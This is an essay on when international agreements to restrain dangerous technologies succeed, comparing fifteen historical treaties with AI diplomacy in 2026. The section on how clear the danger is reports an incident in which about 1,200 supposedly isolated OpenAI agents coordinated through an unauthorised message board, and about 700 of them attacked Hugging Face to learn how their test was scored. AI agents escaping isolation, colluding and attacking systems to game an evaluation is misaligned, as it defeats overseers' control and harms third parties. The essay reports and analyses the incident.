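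The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the CCW adopted the laser ban under the same rule, though it had far fewer members then. Several campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as the opponents of landmines did. The countries that want one could then agree on a clear definition without vetoes. The treaty would bind few of the countries that make the weapons, but it might still put pressure on them, as the landmine ban did on the United States.

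## What the cases show when compared

A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out Russia and the United States would be an agreement, but it would not bind the countries that matter most. Many of the earlier cases also have mixed results. The table below rates fifteen of them. The danger and distribution columns show how clear the danger and the distribution were to the parties when serious bargaining began, and the cost column shows how much the parties that mattered expected to give up. The last three columns apply the three tests of success. The year is when the parties settled a text or gave up, and a dash means the parties that mattered had no agreement to keep.

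| Case | Danger | Distribution | Cost of restraint | Did the parties that mattered join? | Did they give much up? | Did they keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Most | Yes, as it turned out | No |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Clear | Clear | Low | Most | Little | Mostly |
| Atomic control, 1946 | Clear | Clear | High | No | – | – |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Partly clear | Partly clear | Low | Yes | Little | Yes |
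| Partial test ban, 1963 | Partly clear | Clear | High for a full ban, low for a partial one | Three of five | Little | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Clear for weapons | Unclear for the Moon | Low | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Clear | Clear | Low for most, high for a few | Most | A few did | Mostly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly clear | Partly clear | Low | Yes | Little | Not the Soviet Union |
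| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Unclear | Partly clear | Low | Yes | Little | Yes |
| The Moon's resources, 1979 | Unclear | Partly clear | Unknown | No | – | – |
| Seabed mining, 1982 | Unclear | Partly clear | High | Not until 1994 | Less after 1994 | Mostly |
| Ozone, 1987 | Partly clear | Clear | High, then falling | Yes, in time | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Partly clear | Partly clear | Low | Yes | Little | Yes |
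| Landmines, 1997 | Clear | Clear | Low for most, high for some | Not the United States, Russia or China | Some did | Mostly, until 2025 |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Clear | Partly clear | Low for cloned babies, rising for embryo research | No | – | – |

Only the ozone treaty clearly passes all three tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes next closest, because several countries that could have built a bomb agreed not to.

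### Danger

Knowing the danger helped less than one might expect. In six cases the parties understood the danger well when they started bargaining. Talks on two of these, atomic control and cloning, ended without a treaty, and three of the largest military powers stayed out of the landmine ban. But biologists restricted recombinant DNA research while the harm was still hypothetical.

The other three cases with an unclear danger went badly, but two of them, the talks on the Moon and the seabed, prove little because they were mainly about profits. The subjects on which governments bargained twice provide better evidence. Governments kept the 1925 gas ban much better than the 1899 one, and they moved from halving CFCs to ending them after scientists explained the ozone hole. In both cases, governments also had less to lose from restraint the second time. By 1925 armies knew that gas rarely won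 battles, and by 1990 chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. Knowledge of the danger probably contributed, but these comparisons cannot isolate its effect.

A sudden shock can prompt governments to negotiate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, includes the lesson that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most of them fail. The plan for international ownership of uranium mines became possible in this way after Hiroshima, but it failed. The quick agreements after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl were much more modest.

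### Distribution

In six cases it was clear from the start who held the advantage or would bear the burden, and all but atomic control produced an agreement. This gives little support to the idea that a known winner prevents agreement.

Whether a rule would take away the leader's advantage matters more than timing. The Baruch Plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly on the bomb. The seabed rules would have made mining companies share their sites and technology, and American firms feared similar rules for the Moon. In all three cases, the leaders rejected the bargain or held out for terms their rivals would not accept. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and the ozone treaty let chemical companies profit from replacement chemicals.

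A rule that protects the leading country can put off the others. The same review cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan fits this argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the exception. It locked in the lead of five countries, yet nearly every other country joined, and most of them gave up little by joining.

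Governments came closest to a real veil of uncertainty when they negotiated over gas shells in 1899 and claims to the Moon in 1966, and they reached agreement both times. The gas ban collapsed in the first major war in which an army thought gas might help it, but the ban on claims survived the American landing. Uncertainty can lead governments to sign an agreement, but once the uncertainty is gone they need another reason to comply.

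Cloning is an exception in the opposite direction. Hardly anyone expected to profit from cloned babies, yet the talks failed over the status of the embryo. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn 1995), a survey of research on international rules and institutions, describes conflicts about values as the hardest kind to solve. It describes disputes over goods as relatively easy when each side cares about how much it gets, not how its share compares with its rival's.

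### Cost of restraint

How much the parties had to give up fits the results best. In all six cases where restraint simply required little sacrifice, most or all of the important parties joined, and they largely kept to five of the six agreements. The exception is the biological weapons treaty, where Washington thought it was giving up a weapon of little value but Moscow evidently thought the weapon was worth more.

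Two cases do not fit the pattern. The ozone treaty succeeded although it forced a large industry to abandon its product. Its negotiators had substitutes and a fund to help with the cost. The cloning negotiations failed although no government had a programme to cancel. They faced a moral objection that money could not resolve.

Agreement is often harder to reach once a weapon is in use, though trying earlier does not reliably succeed. One reason, according to Scharre and Lamberth, is that when an army depends on a weapon, officials inside the bureaucracy will defend it. But they add that armies may also refuse to give up a new weapon because they cannot yet tell how useful it will be, which was part of Mahan's objection in 1899. Watts found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate, while the record on novel ones is mixed.

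Agreement can also become easier again when governments have less to lose from it. Industrial countries joined the seabed rules after mining had come to look unprofitable and negotiators had changed the terms. After the Cold War, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed stocks that they had spent decades building. But such a change can take a long time, and a government cannot plan on it.

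*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because other countries can copy a design that already works. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree. They think export limits at best slow a technology's spread, and work better when outsiders have difficulty making it themselves. Nuclear weapons are difficult to build, which helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unmanned aircraft are easier to build, and their rapid spread has badly strained an informal 1987 agreement on missile exports.

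### Signing and keeping

Early rules seem easier to agree on because they require less. Governments or scientists readily accepted early rules on Antarctica, space weapons, blinding lasers and recombinant DNA because they had to give up little at the time. The early rules on mining the Moon and the seabed threatened future profits, and the leading countries refused them.

An early rule faces a harder test when countries have to give up something to keep it. At least four early rules have reached that point. Germany broke the gas ban, and most great powers declined to renew the ban on bombs from balloons when aircraft became practical. The United States has kept to the ban on claiming the Moon since landing there, and the European ban on heritable genetic changes has remained in place since the invention of a tool for making them. The two rules that failed covered weapons that might decide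 a war, while the two that have held require countries to give up much less.

Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. The gas ban of 1899 was legally binding but failed in World War I, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 to restrict exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has generally worked.

But treaties can restrain a government that is tempted to break them. Levy and colleagues describe Harald Müller's study of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Influential officials in Washington wanted a defence programme that would have violated the treaty, and others in Moscow pressed ahead with a forbidden radar station. In both capitals, people who thought the treaty served their country invoked it against these projects, arguing that a breach would harm the country's reputation. The treaty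 lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Existing rules also seem to survive bad relations better than unfinished negotiations do. When East-West relations worsened between 1979 and 1984, earlier arrangements on Baltic pollution, the status of Berlin and incidents at sea continued with little damage. Cooperation suffered on subjects without settled rules, such as the working conditions of foreign journalists. This is one of the better arguments for settling even a modest rule while governments are on speaking terms. That argument has limits, as Wasil and colleagues show with New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would respect the numerical limits, but checking compliance had become harder.

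Few treaties have provisions for a change in the stakes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the exit terms of several agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological weapons treaty and the ozone treaties. None sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single country. A country dissatisfied with a treaty that is hard to revise therefore has to accept it, cheat or leave.

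### Rival explanations

Small groups should find it easier to agree, and twelve governments settled the Antarctic Treaty faster than the whole United Nations settled the seabed. Scharre and Lamberth note that the superpowers could handle very complicated arms treaties because only two sides had to accept them. But atomic control failed in 1946 even though it depended mainly on two governments, while the ozone treaty now includes every country. The number of parties matters less when a few countries make most of the product and the rest can be paid to join.

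Military value explains much of the record on weapons, but it is mostly another name for what states give up by restraining themselves. It does not explain the ozone or cloning cases. It also changes, as it did for the countries that left the landmine treaty.

Many of the successful limits left countries a substitute for what they gave up. They could still use lasers to dazzle soldiers instead of blinding them, test nuclear weapons underground instead of in the air, and put warheads on ordinary missiles instead of in orbit. Substitutes seem especially important for late agreements, when people already depend on the technology, but they are not enough by themselves. Biologists first made stem cells from human skin in 2007, but this alternative to cloning did not revive the cloning treaty.

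**Ease of verification.** Timing also matters here, in a way that the three unknowns don't cover. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and industries use it. Wide use matters because inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the treaty. They found almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses look alike, such as drones and cyber weapons.

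Both features can change with time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because missiles and space rockets used similar boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and stood on open pads, so the two sides could limit missiles without inspections. By contrast, each side could tell what the other's satellites were for in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

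Verification does not explain everything either. The 1925 gas protocol had no inspectors and relied largely on fear of reprisal instead. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls, also helped defeat an inspection system for biological weapons.

Hostility between great powers clearly hurt the talks of 1946, and the First World War stopped negotiations over the Arctic islands of Svalbard for six years. Yet the superpowers agreed on the Antarctic Treaty during the Cold War and the Outer Space Treaty during the Vietnam War. In June 1979 they signed a second treaty limiting long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. Their general relationship was the same in both negotiations, so it cannot explain why only one produced a treaty.

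Levy and colleagues report little support for the theory that a dominant country has to create the rules. The United States was never more dominant than in 1946, when it failed to get agreement on international control of atomic energy. Australia started the campaign that led to a mining ban in Antarctica, and Canada led the campaign against landmines. The same survey finds that individual leaders played an important part in nearly every success. But failed efforts also had energetic individuals, including Bohr, so this finding doesn't show that such leaders make success more likely.

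### Limits of the evidence

If each of the three unknowns can be low, middling or high, there are 27 possible combinations, but the table has only 15 cases. With six rival explanations as well, it is impossible to separate the causes statistically. The cases are also not independent. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine treaty probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

The ratings are another weakness, especially the ratings of how much governments had to lose by signing. A rater who knows that they signed will tend to conclude that they had little to lose. The dates are also uncertain. Levy and colleagues note that two decades or more often pass between an issue's first appearance and an agreement, so an agreement that looks early may have followed years of failure.

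Historians remember these cases because something dramatic happened, and some apparent restraint may just be a technology that fizzled. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to exclude such technologies by counting a case only if someone might have expected substantial value from the technology and held back because of harm to others. Antarctic mining would probably fail that test. The project's early studies also went beyond treaties, covering geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023).

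In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people also make the opposite mistake, dismissing real restraint because they assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they gave up. But motives are hard to establish in his broader list of cases. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though the batteries of the time were also poor.

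The largest gap in this comparison is failed attempts that drew little notice. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 different years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and not all of these efforts produced an agreement. Minor proposals left much less of a record.

### What a better test would need

A better test would start with a list of technologies instead of a list of treaties. Vaynman and Volpe come closest to this. They set rules for including a technology before comparing results, and checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. But they were studying verification, and they included only weapons that states had armed themselves with. Their list would therefore miss bans so successful that nobody ever built the weapon, which are the cases that matter most to people who favour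 early agreement.

Researchers would also need to rate danger, distribution and cost from documents written before the outcome, such as intelligence estimates, budgets and company plans. The raters should not know how the talks ended.

The most useful comparisons would follow one technology through several attempts at agreement, because more of the background stays the same. Gas, the seabed and ozone already allow this roughly. To find failed attempts, a researcher could search the records of the United Nations General Assembly and its disarmament committees for proposals that no other government took up, then trace what happened to each technology over the next twenty years.

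## What states have agreed on AI, and how concrete its stakes are

Artificial intelligence meets one condition of a better test, because anyone rating its stakes today does so without knowing how negotiations over it will end. Governments have been negotiating since 2023, mainly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly everything they have agreed to is voluntary.

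### Declarations, a convention and a UN panel

| Date | Agreement | Who accepted it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Cooperation on research and more meetings |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Published safety policies, voluntarily |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign | Protection of human rights, with exemptions for defence |
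| November 2024 | US-China statement | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Nothing binding |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The General Assembly | Expert reports and yearly meetings |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | Nothing binding |

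A year after the release of ChatGPT, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The harm was still hypothetical, and the statement committed them to very little.

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each member also chooses how to apply it to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. China took no part in drafting it. The 2024 nuclear statement involved both the United States and China, but neither was planning to let a machine decide on a launch, so they gave up little, as the superpowers did when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

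The UN panel of 40 scientists summarises the evidence on AI for governments. It resembles the expert panels of the ozone treaty, except that there is no AI treaty with limits that governments could tighten in response to its findings. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against it.

### The US-China talks of September 2026

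American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, but the talks did not become regular. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but left it informal, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's. China called the charge groundless.

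Twelve days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

The public statements that week were much less cooperative. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the heads of two leading American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international rules. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then work out how to verify one another's promises.

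On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he added. Xi then stood beside him and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump's Treasury secretary was meanwhile proposing a formal channel to Beijing.

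Both governments published the results on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would establish a channel for reporting SI incidents. In its one-page statement, China also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

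The channel has precedents in the 1963 hotline and the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. That convention described the kind of accident it covered, but the American and Chinese statements do not define an incident. Lim and Kok also note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the channel can work without trust, because each side only has to accept that it is vulnerable too. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thinks the channel would be easy to set up, but he doubts that the two governments will use it well. He notes that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap, because the company running a model is likely to learn of an accident before its government does.

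### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. The two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

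Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements.

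Bessent gave two versions of this promise in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that a human has a part in "any military decisions", and the other was that no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second version would permit a drone to choose and kill a soldier by itself in a battle that a general had ordered. That same night in Geneva, American and Russian opposition kept a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons out of the final text.

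*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, mentions Xi's call to guard against AI's security risks but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the evidence for the understanding is one American official's description.

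### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

On 9 November, between the two summits, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on frontier AI that about 50 people joined, many by video. The meeting produced a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the leaders of nine countries as signers: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan.

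The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Policymakers promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. The developers' most specific promise was to build mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would miss accidents that happen earlier.

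Other promises are looser. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Few of the companies that build the most capable models are therefore based in countries that joined, and the Call depends on the American companies that signed without their government.

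In July, China launched a separate group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of its founders, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Poorer countries raised much the same objection to the rules on ozone and the seabed.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). Governments met a shorter deadline after Chernobyl, but they were mostly making existing guidelines legally binding. Independent oversight is more like the inspections that delayed a full nuclear test ban for decades.

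### How clear is the danger?

Until recently, most of the evidence about dangerous AI came from laboratory tests and argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

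After this episode, a government can no longer dismiss loss of control as science fiction. But nobody can use it to estimate how often such incidents will happen or how bad a later one might be. The agents attacked a company's computers in pursuit of a test score, and it takes further argument to show that similar behavior could lead to a catastrophe.

People close to the incident also drew opposite lessons from it. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for testing, verification and shared alerts. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, whose makers keep them on their own servers. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model, which anyone can download and run. He concluded that the greater risk is that a few companies and countries will control the technology.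 Roytburg adds that a few rich companies could most easily afford the testing regime Altman and Amodei want.

Within weeks, investigators had established a good deal about what happened, but people still disagree about the remedy. By contrast, aircraft measurements largely settled the dispute over the ozone hole.

Governments also disagree about where the danger lies. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei, in a September essay that called for slowing down to improve safety, also argued that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A government that sees its rival's models as the danger has a reason to speed up its own work, so clearer evidence of harm may not produce more restraint.

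There is no agreed level of AI capability below which everyone is safe, and no government can say how much restraint would be enough. This kind of uncertainty broke down cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

### Who is ahead, and who will stay ahead?

The United States has the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. China is further behind in making the chips that train and run them. Bessent put the chip gap at "probably many years", though he was defending his government's export controls at the time. Both governments know roughly where they stand, so neither is negotiating behind a veil of uncertainty about who leads today.

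It is much harder to say who will be ahead in five years. If distillation works as well as American officials allege, followers can copy part of a lead cheaply. But if the best models help their owners build better ones, a lead of a few months could grow. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and most American officials overestimated how long it would last.

Uncertainty about the future can help states agree, as it did on claims to the Moon, when both superpowers wanted insurance against losing the race there. On AI, though, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. An equal limit on all frontier models would preserve the current ranking, and Chinese officials could reasonably see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way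 to lock in an American lead.

An obvious side payment would be looser American controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg reports were one of Xi's main requests in September. But the chips would help China close the gap, so the United States would be giving up part of its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department instead tightened the controls and extended them to chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The ozone fund was far easier to offer because rich countries gave up a little money but no advantage.

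### What restraint would cost

How much a party gives up by accepting restraint depends on the measure. With a telephone line, it gives up almost nothing. Testing models before release delays them somewhat, but a company can survive that. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, though he did not say that it would wait while a rival kept going.

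A general limit on more capable models would be expensive. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than 300 billion dollars of bonds this year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Lenders, pension funds, construction firms and the companies themselves now depend on continued growth. This is the kind of lock-in Collingridge described, and it has built up in about four years, whereas CFCs took decades to spread.

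Lock-in can weaken. Industrial countries accepted the seabed rules after metal prices had fallen. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026. If investors came to expect less from AI, firms would lose less by slowing down. But governments might just as easily respond by protecting a threatened industry, and a two-month fall is weak evidence for either outcome.

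Armed forces are also coming to rely on AI. Neither army in Ukraine will readily give up drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Many military uses of AI are harder to separate from civilian ones than a warhead is from a reactor, because the same model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies with these features.

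General-purpose AI has no obvious substitute like those that replaced CFCs, because anything that did the same work would raise much the same worries. Particular uses may have substitutes, such as having a human officer make a launch decision.

### Early for some uses, late for others

As of December 2026, AI has produced a first serious warning but no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The current leader is known, but the eventual winner is not. Negotiators are already late in seeking restraint, which gets harder as companies borrow and armies adapt. By the earlier table's ratings, the danger and distribution are partly clear, and the cost of any broad limit is high.

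The 1987 ozone talks are the closest match on those ratings, but the AI powers have no substitute for AI and are military rivals. They are more like the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis, which both had nuclear weapons and quickly settled for a hotline and a partial test ban. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the American and Chinese governments agreed on an alert channel they had not yet designed. The attack may have hurried them, though Trump and Xi had already discussed a dialogue in May.

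It is too late to settle general rules for AI before governments know their interests, but they can still agree on rules for uses that no government yet depends on. Biden and Xi did this in 2024 when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Letting AI choose which targets a drone attacks was probably also such a use ten years ago, but governments would now lose far more by giving it up.

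Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their governments publish a definition of an AI incident there, each will have told the other for the first time what it must report.

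## When to negotiate which AI agreement

The American and Chinese governments are designing an alert channel, which is one of the smallest agreements they could make on AI. One of the largest would settle how they share power if AI makes one of them far stronger than the other. Some researchers want governments to make that agreement soon, because it may be possible only while neither side knows which of them would be stronger.

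### The case for dealing early

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI took over much of scientific research and squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade. Many people who expect this would leave the resulting problems until very capable AI can help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, since there is little point in searching without AI for drugs that it will soon find much faster. But they argue that some opportunities will close before AI can help.

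One reason to negotiate early is that treaties can take years to conclude, and AI might not speed this up much. Another is that early rules tend to last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for almost sixty years. Some early agreements could just postpone a decision. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send spacecraft to settle other star systems until people have had time to work out how to govern the settlements.

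The most important opportunity depends on the parties not knowing who will come out ahead. Today the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect each country to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. After the race, the winner would have no reason to offer the loser anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about domestic politics. Almost all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but once it becomes clear who is best placed to seize it, those people will resist restrictions.

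Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. In the example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will use AI to gain an overwhelming advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each is equally likely to win.

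Racing gives each country about 5,000 units on average, the same as an equal split. But the split is much better for both if they have what economists call logarithmic utility, meaning they value going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so an even chance of each scores 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The race is therefore worth only 100 certain units to each country, and an equal split gives each of them 5,000.

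By the same method, a country with probability p of winning values the race at 10 to the power of 4p, and this is the least it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

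Both countries would accept an equal split of 5,000 units each when both have a chance of winning between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but it must give the leader a larger share. If the leader's chance of winning is 99 per cent, it would want at least 91 per cent of the total.

Waiting makes the bargain worse on average. If the two countries have even odds today but one will have a 90 per cent chance next year, the amount left to bargain over falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country pulls ahead. Forethought concludes that both countries should prefer an early deal, even if one is already ahead. The leader has some reason to hold out because its bargaining position improves on average, but the other country can offer it a larger share to settle now.

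The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If a country values each extra unit equally, the race is worth about 5,000 units to it, so it gains nothing from an equal split. The two countries must also agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95 per cent chance, each will insist on at least 6,310 units, so no division of 10,000 can satisfy both. Such mutual overconfidence is quite plausible, given that most American officials in 1946 badly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last.

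### Who would enforce the deal?

Forethought acknowledges the main objection, that no authority stands above the United States and China to enforce a deal. States often keep agreements to avoid sanctions or a bad reputation. A country about to dominate the world would have little to fear from either, and it would have the strongest reason to break the deal when the other country most needed it.

One possible answer is for the two countries to grow at the same pace, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. Cold War missile treaties relied on something similar. This works only if each country can see what the other is building and no single violation can be decisive. A secret AI project might break both conditions. Forethought also suggests that each country could give AI systems the power to punish its own violations, or that the two could jointly build an AI-controlled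 force to uphold the deal. Nobody has tried anything like this, and political leaders may find it too strange to trust. Forethought is still more hopeful than not, though it calls these deals the least tractable of the kinds it considers.

The other serious objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could make a similar mistake with resources whose uses it cannot yet imagine. It could reduce the risk by committing only a fraction of them, or by signing for a fixed period. But whichever country is stronger when a fixed-term deal ends can demand better terms, so both may spend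 the period racing to be the stronger one.

### The case against early treaties

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that governments will almost never agree on AI rules in advance. The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply, so it can use its own laws to change how companies develop AI and needs little from other countries. Verification would require both great powers to reveal strategic secrets, such as how they train their models.

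Leicht adds that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a treaty that starts with deepfakes and jobs may have to deal with weapons by the time it is ready to sign. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer markets. It nearly failed when AI became politically prominent and heads of government, who had their own priorities, took over from the officials who had drafted it.

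He expects agreements to be narrow and to follow events. His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty, which came once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships, and the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. He would like researchers to prepare short proposals that leaders can adopt in a crisis, because hurried leaders can also make terrible treaties. The American-Chinese alert channel fits his forecast well, because the two governments chose a narrow measure at a leaders' summit two months after a serious incident.

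Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not want a treaty at all. They think China would cheat while American law forced American companies to comply. They also think slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in models and chips. They see nothing for inspectors to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them, an approach they think could work for another five to ten years.

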